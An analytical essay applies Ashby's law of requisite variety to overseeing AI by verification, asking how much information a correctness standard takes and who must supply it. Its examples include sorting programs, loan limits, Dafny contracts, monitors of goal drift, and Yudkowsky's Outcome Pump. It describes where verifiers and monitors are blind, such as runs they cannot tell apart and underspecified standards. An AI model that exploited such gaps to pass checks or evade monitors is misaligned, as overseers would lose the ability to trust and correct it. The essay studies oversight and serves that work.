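# Who Supplies the Standard of Correctness When AI Is Overseen by Verification

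## Ashby's law, checking as a reply to it, and the question that remains

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Roughly, anyone who wants to keep a situation within acceptable limits needs a range of responses to match the range of things that can go wrong. Some writers on AI safety have taken up the law because it seems to limit human oversight. An AI system that can do far more than a person can follow seems able to go wrong in more ways than any person can respond to. One answer is that people can check the finished work instead of following everything, and checking is often easier than doing. But checking means comparing the work with a standard of what counts as correct. The open question is how much it takes to state that standard, and whether the people in charge have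 to do it themselves.

### The law

Ashby introduces the law as a game between two players. D, for disturbance, moves first and picks a row of a table. R, for regulator, sees the move and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is in the target set, the set of outcomes that count as acceptable. A disturbance is anything that threatens to push a result out of bounds, and a regulator is whatever acts to keep the result in bounds. For example, a thermostat counteracts cold draughts, and an automatic pilot counteracts gusts of wind. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or options, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits.

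The table below, in the same style, sets six disturbances against three responses.

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |
| 4 | d | e | f |
| 5 | e | f | d |
| 6 | f | d | e |

Suppose R wants outcome a every time. R can get it against moves 1, 2 and 3 by playing α, γ and β respectively. The last three rows contain no a, so the best R can do there is to get a single other outcome, such as d, by playing α, γ and β in turn. R can therefore reduce the six disturbances to two outcomes, but not to one.

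The same limit holds for every table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In such a table a given outcome can appear at most once in each column. With c columns it appears at most c times in all, so it can serve for at most c of the rows. If there are r rows, R therefore needs at least r/c different outcomes to cover them, which here is 6/3 = 2. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

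V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

where V_O is the variety of the outcomes, V_D that of the disturbances and V_R that of the responses. Six disturbances make about 2.58 bits and three responses about 1.58, which leaves one bit, or two outcomes. With the disturbances fixed, only more variety in R's moves can lower the minimum. The bound is a floor and no promise that R will reach it. If all eighteen letters in the table were different, R would end up with six outcomes whatever R did.

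The bound depends on the condition about columns. If the same outcome can appear k times in one column, Ashby's bound falls to V_D − log k − V_R. With k = 2, a six-by-three table might let R hold a single outcome. In such tables, some disturbances require no change of response. A tortoise's shell, for example, reduces many different blows and bites to the same negligible effect, so the tortoise doesn't need a separate response to each.

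When its condition holds, the law is as secure as arithmetic. Ashby points out that it concerns possible arrangements in a rectangular table and does not depend on experiment, so no new device or circuit could overthrow it. Anyone who claims an exception has to show that the table for their case does not meet the condition.

### The argument about AI, and the reply

Ashby applied his law to people who try to direct more than they can take in. In one of his exercises, a general faces an army of ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He receives intelligence through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter, a total of 576,000 bits a day against the army's ten million. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. However gifted he is, he cannot achieve complete regulation,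 because a regulator can remove no more disturbance than it can carry as a channel of communication. Ashby matched this limit to a theorem of Claude Shannon's on removing noise from messages, and pursued the match for extremely complex systems in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (reprinted 1991).

The same argument applies to oversight, with AI systems in place of the opposing army and a human overseer in place of the general. More capable systems can do more distinguishable things, but people's capacity to take in and respond to those things stays about the same, so beyond some point people lose control of the outcomes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists Ashby's law among the results from control theory that it considers directly applicable to superintelligent systems, along with Conant and Ashby's theorem that every effective regulator of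 a system must be a model of that system. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents in companies, cites work that uses the law to argue that occasional audits alone cannot match a fleet of agents choosing their own paths. It also cites practitioners who say that human review collapses at the speed and scale of agents. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats the worst case as one in which AI systems bring more variety into the environment than any human system can deal with.

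The reply is that an overseer need not match every action the system can take. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023), a talk on how people might supervise AI work they could not do themselves, proposes the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. A person who could not find a bug in a large program can often confirm one that someone else points out. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could never build. A formal counterpart in computer science is the class NP, the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no computer can solve some of these problems quickly. The talk also reports an experiment in which people given AI-written critiques of a summary found more of its flaws than people without them.

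Leike names some exceptions to the principle: encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than deciding whether a given scribble is your signature. Chin and colleagues describe a practical exception, in which courts face generated evidence that is easy to fake and hard to verify, and scientific venues face more low-quality papers than their moderators can handle. These cases weaken the principle less than they seem to, because it compares checking with producing *good* work, which a forger doesn't need to do. But they show that an overseer may have more checks than it can handle, even if each one is easier than the work it covers.

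The table shows why checking can get round the law. Here the rows are the different pieces of work an AI system might hand in, and the overseer has two responses, accept and reject. In the "accept" column every row has a different outcome, because each piece of work has its own effects once somebody uses it. In the "reject" column every row has the same outcome, because nobody uses the work. That column breaks the condition on which the strict law depends. Since k is now the full number of rows, the looser bound drops below zero, and two responses may be enough for a million pieces of work. An overseer who rejected everything would be perfectly safe but would get nothing done, so the value of the arrangement depends entirely on knowing which work to accept.

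In each of Leike's favourable examples, that knowledge already existed. The rules of a sport define what counts as winning before the match begins. A buyer arrives at the shop with preferences, and a problem in NP comes with the test that its solutions must pass. The examples compare the effort of producing something with the effort of applying a standard that somebody has already settled.

### The terms, with a sorting program as the example

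Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists of numbers. The company is the *overseer*, the person or institution on whose behalf the system's work is accepted or rejected. The company might run the program on some lists and have a second program check the results. That second program is the *verifier*, the procedure, program or judge that decides whether a piece of work meets a stated standard.

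The standard is a *correctness predicate*, a rule that returns "accept" or "reject" for each possible piece of work. The *intended predicate* would accept exactly what the overseer wants accepted. The *specification* is the predicate that the verifier is actually given, in writing or otherwise. The *specification gap* is the set of cases on which the two disagree.

For sorting, the intended predicate has two parts: the output must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input. Suppose the company's engineer writes down only the first part. Given the list 3, 1, 3, the right output is 1, 3, 3, but 0, 0, 0 and 2, 5, 9 are also in order. Of the 1,000 possible outputs of three digits, 220 are in order and only one is right, so the gap contains 219 wrong outputs for this input alone. The verifier would accept all of them even if it applied its rule without error.

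Adding the second part fixes the specification only if it is worded carefully. A verifier that only checks whether each item of one list appears somewhere in the other will pass 1, 1, 3, because it ignores how often an item occurs. A specification can also be too strict. If the engineer requires each number to be larger than the one before, the verifier will reject the correct answer 1, 3, 3. All these mistakes are easy to fix, because everybody involved knows what sorting is and can recognise a wrong result on sight. Leike mentions economic policy as a case where it is unclear whether anybody has a good way of telling what good policy is, and there the engineer would have much less to check a specification against.

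### What the law takes as given

"Target set" and "correctness predicate" are two names for the same thing, because specifying which outcomes are acceptable gives a rule that accepts those outcomes and rejects the rest. So it matters where the target set comes from in the original theory.

In section 12/1 of his book, Ashby says that the goal must be specified before regulation can be discussed. Regulation concerns "essential variables", such as the temperature of a water-bath or the blood volume of an animal, and the set of states in which they have to stay. Both must be "given before all else", because "we must know what is important and what is wanted". These goals differ from case to case. A cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet, while one machine has to keep an incubating room hot and another has to keep a refrigerating room cold. Throughout the book, Ashby assumes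 that outside considerations have already fixed the goal. He therefore takes the essential variables, their acceptable states, the environment and the disturbances as given, and the problem is to find a regulator that keeps the variables within those states.

The inequality also has no term for the target, only terms for the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. In the six-by-three table, R wins every time if the target set is {a, d}. If the target set is {a, b}, R loses against half of D's moves, even though the table and R's three responses are the same and the target set is no smaller. The law gives the minimum number of outcomes that must remain, but which outcomes are acceptable has to be specified separately.

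Ashby's theory allows a target with several conditions, each with its own specification. For example, a thermostat must usually hold the temperature between 36° and 37°C and must also recover from a ten-degree displacement within a minute. The two-part standard for sorting fits this pattern. Ashby also describes a railway signalman handling several trains at once, and says the acceptable outcomes will certainly include "no collision" and probably others. He doesn't list the others, and didn't need to for his purposes, but anyone who wanted to hand the signalman's job to a machine and check its work would have to list them.

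At one point Ashby does treat setting the target as something that takes up variety. He adds a controller, C, who decides what the target is and whom R must obey. If R is a perfect regulator, C has complete control of the outcome, whatever D does. But C still has to communicate the decision to R, and to determine the outcome at 20 bits a second, C needs a channel to R that carries at least that much. In the game, C only picks a letter from a short list that is already given. The game doesn't address what it would take to compose a target set from millions of possible pieces of work.

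Recent proposals for AI oversight leave people in the position of C, setting the goals that Ashby assumed were settled before regulation began. *The CASE Framework* describes a redesign in which machines absorb the variety while humans set the boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and insist that requisite variety applies only to achieving them. Leike hopes that machines will eventually do all the cognitive labour of evaluation so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences, but adds that expressing preferences about a complex task is itself very hard.

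Two questions remain: how much variety it takes to state the target set, counted in bits like the law's other quantities, and who must supply that variety, however much it is. It may take little, if stating a target works like what Ashby called a selection amplifier, a device in which a small choice by the designer leads the machine to make a much larger selection. Or it may take as much as the law seemed to require of the overseer.

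## How to measure the variety in a predicate

Variety belongs to a set of possibilities, not to any one member of the set. So nobody can say how many bits a predicate contains without specifying which other predicates the overseer might have wanted. Ashby illustrates this with two prisoners of war in different countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One country lets prisoners choose between "I am well", "I am slightly ill" and "I am seriously ill", while the other allows only "I am well". The first wife therefore learns something about her husband's health, but the second learns only that he is alive.

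In one exercise, he asks how much design goes into a penny stamp. If the stamp consists of 15,000 printed dots, each at one of ten intensities, someone must supply about 50,000 bits to specify it. If the Queen picks it from three finished drawings, she supplies 1.58 bits. Both figures are correct because they measure choices from different sets. The artists had already made most of the choices before the Queen saw the drawings.

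### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

When a verifier checks an AI system's outputs, there are three sets to count. The variety of the work is the number of distinguishable outputs the system might produce. The variety of the verdict is always one bit, because the verifier can only accept or reject. The variety of the predicates is the number of rules the overseer had to choose from.

The three numbers can differ greatly. A program that sorts lists of three digits has 1,000 possible outputs for a given input, which is about 10 bits of work. The verdict is one bit. A predicate assigns "accept" or "reject" to each of the 1,000 outputs, so there are 2^1000 predicates, and specifying one takes 1,000 bits. If every predicate might be the right one, stating the right one takes as many bits as giving a verdict on every possible output in advance.

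Oversight by checking can need a lot of variety even though the verdict is only yes or no, because the variety of the standard is separate from the variety of the verdict. As the sorting example shows, the standard may need a hundred times more bits than the work, and it can also need fewer.

The count also depends on the observer. Ashby describes a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. Close up there are 64 signals, but a distant observer can't tell which arm is which and sees only 36. A predicate over these signals therefore takes 64 bits to specify close up and 36 at a distance. If the overseer wants to accept "left arm up, right arm down" and reject the reverse, a distant verifier can't apply that rule, even if it is clearly written.

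### A case with eight outputs

Suppose a bank lets an AI system propose loans in eight sizes, numbered 1 (smallest) to 8, and a second program accepts or rejects each proposal. The work has a variety of 3 bits. There are 2^8 = 256 possible predicates, including odd ones such as "accept only sizes 2, 3 and 7", so specifying one takes 8 bits.

Now suppose the bank and the programmer both know the rule will be an upper limit. Only nine predicates remain: the bank may accept nothing, or everything up to size 1, size 2, and so on to size 8. Picking one of nine takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The bank doesn't need to send the other 4.83 bits because both sides already know the rule is an upper limit.

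This is an example of what Ashby calls a constraint, which exists when a set is smaller than it might have been. He says that a would-be regulator with fixed capacity and no other method available can succeed only by finding a constraint. His everyday example is British traffic lights, whose three lamps could show eight combinations but show only four.

The advantage of a constraint grows with the number of outputs, as these figures for the bank show.

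| Possible loan sizes | Variety of the work | Variety of the verdict | To pick any predicate | To pick an upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 8 bits | 3.17 bits |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1 bit | 16 bits | 4.09 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 bit | 1,024 bits | 10.00 bits |

Each extra bit in the work doubles the number of bits needed to specify an unrestricted predicate, but adds less than one bit to the number needed to specify a limit. So when a system can produce more outputs, the person who states the standard doesn't necessarily have much more to specify. The increase depends on whether the overseer's wishes for the new outputs follow from something both sides already know.

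The overseer can also choose in stages, but the bits selected at each stage must add up to the total required. In Ashby's example, identifying one card in a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits. Someone who makes a 2-bit selection and then a 3-bit selection is still 0.7 bits short, whatever method they use.

### Applying the law a second time

Ashby comes close to the problem of specifications when he treats design as a message from a designer to a machine. He imagines the designer doing the whole job by telephone, so that the traffic on the line measures how much the designer supplies. In one of his exercises, a designer must fix three resistances, each at one of seven values. There are 343 combinations, and "by the law of Requisite Variety" the designer must supply 8.42 bits to reduce them to one. If each resistance can instead be any whole number of ohms from 10 to 100, the designer must supply 19.5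 bits.

A specification is also a message from the overseer to the verifier. Ashby did not apply his law to it. The following illustration is this report's own, not a result from the literature.

In the first application of the law, the disturbance was the work that the AI system might submit, and the response was to accept or reject it. Here the disturbance is the intended predicate, P*, because as far as the verifier knows, it could be any of several predicates. The response is the specification, S. The outcome is the specification gap, the list of outputs on which P* and S differ, and the overseer wants that list to be empty.

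If there are only two possible outputs, A and B, and the overseer has only two specifications to choose from, the game fits in a small table. Each cell shows the gap.

| What the overseer wants to accept | Specification: "accept only A" | Specification: "accept both" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A | A and B |
| Only A | empty | B |
| Only B | A and B | A |
| Both | B | empty |

No column contains the same gap twice, however many outputs there are, because two intended predicates that differed from a specification on exactly the same outputs would be the same predicate. Ashby's strict condition therefore holds. It failed in the first application because rejecting any piece of work led to the same result. Here four rows and two columns leave at least 4/2 = 2 different gaps. The overseer can reach this minimum by sending "accept only A" in the first two rows and "accept both" in the last two.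 The verifier then always treats B correctly, but it accepts A even when the overseer doesn't want it.

The bank's case works the same way. There are 256 rows, and a 3-bit specification gives the bank eight columns, so at least 256/8 = 32 different gaps remain, or 5 of the 8 bits.

A more general form of the bound allows for some predicates being likelier than others:

H(P* given S) ≥ H(P*) − H(S)

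H is entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. It equals the variety in bits when all the possibilities are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise. H(P* given S) is the uncertainty about the intended predicate that remains after someone reads the specification. The sum of H(S) and H(P* given S) is the uncertainty about P* and S together, which can't be less than the uncertainty about P* alone. This proves that H(S) is at least H(P*) minus H(P* given S). Everything the overseer passes to the verifier about the standard counts towards H(S), whether it is a sentence, a formula or a set of worked examples.

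The bound applies to exact agreement, which an overseer may not need. If the bank can tolerate one wrong verdict among the eight loan sizes, 5 bits are enough instead of 8. A construction from the theory of error-correcting codes gives a list of 32 predicates such that each of the 256 differs from one on the list in at most one verdict. The inequality treats all wrong verdicts alike, but whether one is tolerable depends on which one it is. Wrongly refusing the smallest loan might lose the bank a customer, while wrongly granting the largest might do it much more harm.

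### What shared background does to the demand

The figure of 8 bits was based on the assumption that the verifier's programmer knew nothing about what the bank wanted, which is rarely true. If K stands for everything both sides already know, the specification only has to resolve H(P* given K), the uncertainty that remains once K is taken into account. When both sides know that the rule is a limit and all nine limits are equally likely, the inequality implies that a 3-bit specification leaves at least 0.17 bits open. The best the bank can do is 0.22 bits. Eight messages can't cover nine limits, so two of the limits have to share a message, and in two cases out of nine the verifier is left with one bit of doubt about which of them the bank meant.

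Background knowledge can also be uncertain. Suppose the programmer is 90 per cent sure that the rule is a limit, with the nine limits equally likely, and otherwise considers the remaining 247 predicates equally likely. The entropy is then about 4.1 bits, so on average the bank has to send roughly half as much as before. But in the most efficient code, each of the 247 other predicates takes more than 11 bits, because the bank must first correct the programmer's expectation and then say what it wants. Compared with having no expectations at all, shared expectations therefore let an overseer with ordinary wishes say less, but require one who needs an exception to say more.

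If the overseer supplies too little information to remove the remaining uncertainty, the verifier still runs some predicate. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, distinguishes two interpretations of the law of requisite variety. The familiar one compares the variety of a regulator with the variety of the disturbances. The other is that the available information limits how much appropriate selection anyone can make, and that with too little information some decisions become arbitrary. The second interpretation is the one that fits specifications. In the bank's case, somebody's default settings, guesses or habits decide the verdicts that the overseer left open.

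### Description length

Entropy requires a list of candidate predicates and some idea of how likely each one is. For most real standards, nobody has such a list. Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't need one. It is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces an object. For a predicate, that means the shortest program that returns the right verdict on every possible output.

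The definition needs a fixed programming language. Switching to another language changes the lengths by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. The constant hardly matters for long descriptions, but it can be larger than a short description. There is no general method for finding the shortest program. Any program for a predicate gives an upper bound on its description length, but we may not know whether a much shorter one exists.

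Still, most predicates have no short description. If each output is 10 bits long, there are 1,024 possible outputs and 2^1024 predicates. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of 1,000 bits or less, and each describes at most one predicate. So fewer than one predicate in 2^23, or about 8.4 million, has a description of 1,000 bits or less. Nearly all the rest can't be described much more briefly than by listing all 1,024 verdicts. For outputs of forty characters at 8 bits each, such a list would need one bit for each of the 2^320 possible outputs, or about 10^96 bits, while Ashby puts the number of atoms in the visible universe at about 10^73.

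An overseer may still be able to state a standard for forty characters of text, because intended predicates aren't random draws from the set of all predicates. People want things for reasons, and a reason usually covers many cases at once. For three-digit lists there are a million pairs of input and output, so an arbitrary rule about the pairs would take a million bits to specify. The rule that the company in the sorting example wanted fits into one sentence: "the output is in order and contains each item as often as the input does". That sentence is 72 characters, or 576 bits, and it works for lists of any length.

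Ashby gives a comparable example of a water-bath that is subject to one of three disturbances at a time: a cold draught, sunshine, or a cold object put in the water. If 400 disturbances occur in a year, there are 3^400 possible sequences, a variety of 634 bits. But a machine can deal with all of them using a table that gives the right response to each of the three disturbances. With three responses available, only 27 tables are possible, so choosing the right one takes 4.75 bits.

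The count of programs shows that very few of all possible predicates have short descriptions, and the two examples show that some predicates people want are among those few. The examples do not prove that intended predicates are short in general. Whether the standards that matter most in overseeing AI also have short descriptions is a question of fact that no counting argument can settle.

### Borrowed definitions

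A rule's character count can understate its variety when the rule contains words that need definitions of their own. "Reject any answer that would cause harm" has 39 characters, about half as many as the sorting rule, but it is a complete specification only for a verifier that can already tell what causes harm. The definition of what causes harm adds variety too, so the rule's full length is closer to the length of the sentence plus the length of the definition. Similarly, the program for this rule would be tiny in a language with a built-in command for detecting harm, but anyone translating it into an ordinary language would have to write out what the command does.

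The bank might do something similar with the word "prudent". Suppose it sends only two instructions, "accept prudent loans" and "accept all loans". If the bank and the verifier agree on which of the eight sizes are prudent, a one-bit message is enough. The rest of the variety went into agreeing on what the word means, up to 8 bits if "prudent" could have meant any set of sizes. But if the bank counts loans up to size 5 as prudent and the verifier counts loans up to size 7, the gap contains sizes 6 and 7, even though the instruction arrived without error and nobody could find a mistake in its wording.

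Ashby's story of a warder and a prisoner shows how much an earlier agreement can contribute to the meaning of a message. The prisoner's wife asks to send him a cup of coffee. The warder knows the couple may have agreed on a code before the arrest, in which sugar or no sugar would tell the husband whether the authorities have caught his accomplice. The warder can block the code by adding plenty of sugar and telling the prisoner he has done so. Studying the coffee would not reveal what the sugar meant, because that depends on what the couple agreed.

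It is fine for a specification to borrow a definition. The sorting rule borrows the meaning of "in order", which anyone who doubts it can write out in one line: each number is at least as large as the one before. "Harm" can't be defined in one line, and a short specification that uses such a word can depend on a very large amount of agreement. So it makes sense to ask two things about any short specification: how long its borrowed definitions would be if somebody wrote them out, and whether the verifier has the same definitions as the overseer.

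### Which situations a verifier must tell apart

A verifier sometimes also needs to know about the situation, because the same loan may be prudent for one customer and reckless for another. How many different situations must it tell apart? The best-known answer from cybernetics is a theorem about regulators and models.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, count a regulator as most successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as small as possible. They prove that the simplest such regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system. At an airport, for example, the states would include the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel, and the responses would be events in the control tower.

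The proof supposes the opposite, that in some state of the system an optimal regulator's responses sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. The designer could then lower the entropy by shifting some probability from the outcome that is rarer overall to the more common one. For example, two outcomes that occur 60 and 40 per cent of the time have an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.88 at 70 and 30 per cent. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal, so an optimal regulator must get a single outcome in each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the designer can keep one and drop the others, which leaves a mapping from states to responses. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators may be equally successful, but describe them as unnecessarily complex.

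A mapping can send many states to the same response. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, use this feature to move from regulators that act to AI systems that judge the output of other AI systems. They call everything the output was supposed to respect the "world", w. That includes source documents and instructions. Whether an output y is acceptable depends on both, so they write it as a(y, w). A map h that summarises the world for the judge is *adequate* if

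h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y.

The summary may merge two situations only if every possible output would get the same verdict in both.

In their example, a user asks what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. An AI system looks up three passages and answers that they don't contain enough information to determine the cost. This would be a good answer if the passages didn't mention costs, but one of them gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the answer is wrong. A judge that sees only the answer, however capable, receives the same input whether or not the passages mention costs, so it has to give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

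The condition also lets us count the classes that an adequate summary needs. Each situation determines a predicate, which gives the verdict that each possible output deserves in that situation. An adequate summary has to separate two situations when their predicates differ, and can merge them when their predicates are the same. So the smallest adequate summary has as many classes as there are different predicates. If a bank has a million customers and each falls under one of the nine limits, the verifier needs to know only which of nine groups a customer is in, which takes 3.17 bits rather than the 20 needed to identify the customer. One of Ashby's exercises has the same structure. Three resistors, each of 10, 20 or 30 ohms, can be chosen in 27 ways, but if the designer connects them in parallel, only ten different total resistances are possible, so the designer needs to supply 3.32 bits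 instead of 4.75.

The condition also applies to specifications, because the overseer's instruction is part of the world that the output must respect. Different intended predicates are then different situations, and an adequate specification never uses the same words for two of them, so H(P* given S) is zero.

### What the Conant–Ashby theorem proves

The title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper claims more than their theorem proves. Kumar and colleagues report that other researchers reject Conant and Ashby's interpretation of the theorem. In their view, it shows only that an agent that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy, meaning a fixed response for each state. They claim to have proved separately, in a newer theorem, that agents able to generalise across many multi-step goals must contain approximate models of their environment.

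The critics' reading fits the proof, which allows the mapping to send every state to the same response. The tortoise's shell does this, and it would be odd to call the shell a model of the animals that bite it. Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was a problem. They considered examples ranging from a table-top copy of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that is accurate only about the connections, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They admitted that one might seem able to prove almost anything by adjusting the definitions.

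The theorem is also limited by how it measures success. A thermostat that keeps a nursery at exactly 5°C has an outcome entropy of zero because the temperature never varies, and so does an overseer who rejects everything. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem minimises the entropy of the outcome and not its badness. They also report that most of the quantitative predictions they derived from the theory failed in their experiments.

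The adequacy condition still holds, because it doesn't depend on the theorem. If two situations call for different verdicts on the same output and the verifier receives the same information in both, one of its verdicts will be wrong, whatever "model" means. The condition only requires the verifier to distinguish situations that call for different verdicts, which is much weaker than requiring it to have a model of the AI system. The verifier can do this without knowing how the system produced its work.

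### How much of the burden follows from the law

When applied to the work itself, the law puts only a small burden on an overseer who can reject results. An AI system's ability to do more different things than a person can follow does not by itself make checking impossible.

The claim that the variety comes back in the standard depends on the second application. The inequality there is as secure as the first, but it includes the uncertainty about the intended predicate that remains after shared background, which can't be derived from the law. For the bank, this was 8 bits or 3.17, depending on what the programmer knew. For a standard such as "cause no harm", it can't be calculated from the number of things an AI system can do. Estimating it takes evidence about what people want, how regular their wishes are and how much of this information the verifier already has. Anyone who claims that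 the burden is enormous has to show that this uncertainty is large, and anyone who claims that it is small has to show where the rest of the variety came from.

The inequality also doesn't determine who supplies the missing bits. Ashby points out that several selectors can share one selection. A husband might decide that a new car must cost less than £1,000 and leave the rest to his wife, who might narrow the field to two models and toss a coin. The coin toss is a reasonable way to finish choosing a car, but it wouldn't help choose a standard of correctness, because its result has no connection with what the overseer wants. It would settle which predicate the verifier runs without reducing the uncertainty about which one the overseer intended. Anyone or anything that helps state the standard must therefore already have information about the overseer's intentions or be able to get it.

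## The view that the burden returns and the overseer must carry it

If stating the standard takes information about what the overseer wants, the obvious place to get that information is the overseer. On the least hopeful view of checking, there is nowhere else to get it. Checking then moves the difficulty from following the work to stating what the work should be, without making it smaller. The argument has five steps:

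1. A verifier applies a standard that it did not choose.
2. Two cases can look exactly alike in the verifier's record and still deserve different verdicts.
3. Whatever separates them must come from outside that record.
4. The work is meant to serve the overseer's purposes, so those purposes determine which differences matter.
5. The overseer must therefore supply what is missing, and has more to supply as the system becomes able to do more.

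Different writers defend different parts of this argument, and the parts are not equally secure.

### The verifier has only the specification

The first step is the easiest to confirm. In the programming language Dafny, a program comes with a contract, a formal statement of what it guarantees, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses 182 faulty examples based on textbook programs, in which the contract doesn't match the English description of the task. Dafny's verifier passes all 182, including one where the described task is to remove the first element of a list but the contract specifies removing the last.

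The examples come from a benchmark whose designers required faulty contracts to pass, so the figure doesn't measure how common such mistakes are. A better verifier still wouldn't catch them, because the verifier isn't given the English description. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a problem of "specification adequacy" and separates it from "verifier integrity", which concerns whether an AI system can tamper with the check.

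### When the record can't settle the verdict

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the most careful defence of the next two steps in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They consider an AI system that works towards a goal G, set by a "principal", the person or institution with the authority to set it. The system leaves an internal record of every input, state, output and log it can read. "Drift" occurs when the goal the system actually pursues departs from G. A monitor tries to certify whether drift has occurred, and must be right about every run that could happen in the deployment.

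Their Proposition 1 assumes that two possible runs have the same complete record, although only one has drifted (A1), and that the monitor reads only the record (A2). The monitor must then be wrong about one of the two runs, by the same reasoning as in the adequacy condition of Kumar and colleagues. Using a larger monitor or adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

One of their examples is a reference in a paper's bibliography, which lists authors, a title, a journal and a year, and looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists. Even a careful reader of the citing paper can't tell without searching the literature. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

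In another example, a coding agent has to update service *a*, but reaches it through an alias, a name that the deployment system translates into an actual service. The alias leads to *a* in one environment and *b* in another. The agent's program, its inputs and all the responses it receives are the same in both. Authenticated information about which service the alias leads to would remove the ambiguity.

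Li and colleagues use "anchor" for any point where such information or judgment enters. Anchors don't have to come during the work. Li and colleagues sort tasks into five tiers. In the first, a machine can check each output, as in checking proofs, compiling programs and reconciling payments. When the record settles every verdict, A1 fails and the number of anchors needed during a run can fall almost to zero. The remaining risk, called the specification gap, is that the specification departs from the intended goal. In this tier, the person who used to watch the work has to get the specification right before the work starts.

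But Proposition 1 proves less about standards than this suggests. G is the same in both runs, and only the environment differs. In both examples, the missing information is a fact about the world, such as whether a paper exists or where an alias leads. Li and colleagues take the standard as given in their proof, as Ashby did in section 12/1, and they state that a goal set from outside does not by itself produce two runs that the record can't tell apart.

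To support a conclusion about the standard, the argument has to use a different pair of cases, in which the work and the specification are the same but the overseer's intentions differ. One such pair uses the sorting specification that requires only order. If the input is 3, 1, 3 and the output is 0, 0, 0, a company that wants its own numbers back should reject the output, but a company that only needs some ordered list to test a display should accept it. This pair is easy to find because the specification is so incomplete. A complete specification would allow no such pair, so anyone who uses the argument has to show that the specification in question is incomplete.

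### Turning a legal condition into something a verifier can check

With legal standards, writing down the rule may not be enough. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) asks when an AI agent's records can establish a finding of fact, such as whether confidential information stayed where it belonged. In his example, one agent in a company is permitted to read documents about an unannounced deal, and another is permitted to send messages to the company's trading desk. A breach occurs only if information from the documents reaches the desk, and a log of the two actions with their times and permissions doesn't show whether it did.

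Janssen argues that the record needs two additions. The first is a classification that links events to legal categories, which in this case means identifying which documents are confidential and which messages go to traders. The second is the relation on which the finding depends, which in this case is whether the message derives from the documents. In Ashby's terms, a legal condition becomes an essential variable only when somebody makes it measurable, provides a channel for sensing it, and connects it to a decision rule and an intervention, none of which happens just because a law forbids the breach.

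Janssen claims only that the additions are necessary. Even with them, someone could classify a document falsely or act on the finding too late. He has designed an experiment with three panels of experts, each working from a different kind of record, but reports no results. His criterion also leaves out fairness, transparency and other properties that can't be settled by pointing to particular events, so it doesn't cover some of the standards that are hardest to state.

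The example supports the claim that the burden returns, but not that one overseer carries it. Legislators supply the prohibition, company lawyers decide which documents it covers, and engineers build the system that traces where information goes. Most of the variety in the finished check comes from people who never see the whole check.

### How much might be missing

Proposition 1 also doesn't establish how much information is missing. A verdict is a single bit, so one bit per ambiguous run is always enough. A thousand runs that all depend on where one alias leads need only one bit in total, while a thousand that each depend on a separate fact may need a thousand. A paper with 40 references needs at most 40 yes-or-no answers about whether the cited works exist, and a program could get those answers from a library catalogue. The argument needs further support to show that a great deal of information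 is missing.

That source is usually *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). The essay describes an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes a chosen outcome happen by resetting time until it does. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so you identify her from a photograph and tell it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way from the centre.

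You could add a condition to the wish against explosions, but then your mother might fall from a window and break her neck. You could also exclude collapsing walls, or someone carrying out her body after the fire is out. Yudkowsky argues that such additions are never enough, because they record your verdicts on particular events without the values that produced them. You want her alive, healthy and not traumatised. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you'd rather avoid it. He accepts that a finite message could describe all the judgments you would make, but denies that it would be short, and concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality".

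This claim about description length is the reason to expect that some standards can't be stated briefly. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the length, and the story depends on two features of the device.

A short standard is much more dangerous when something searches hard for the outcome that scores best. Suppose that, without the device, your mother has a 30 per cent chance of an ordinary rescue and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion throws her clear. If the device only rules out futures in which she is still inside, rescue remains 300,000 times likelier than the explosion. The explosion becomes likelier than rescue only if the device favours it more than 300,000 times as strongly as it favours rescue, which a rule that rewards distance could do. Yudkowsky allows for this difference by exempting genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent".

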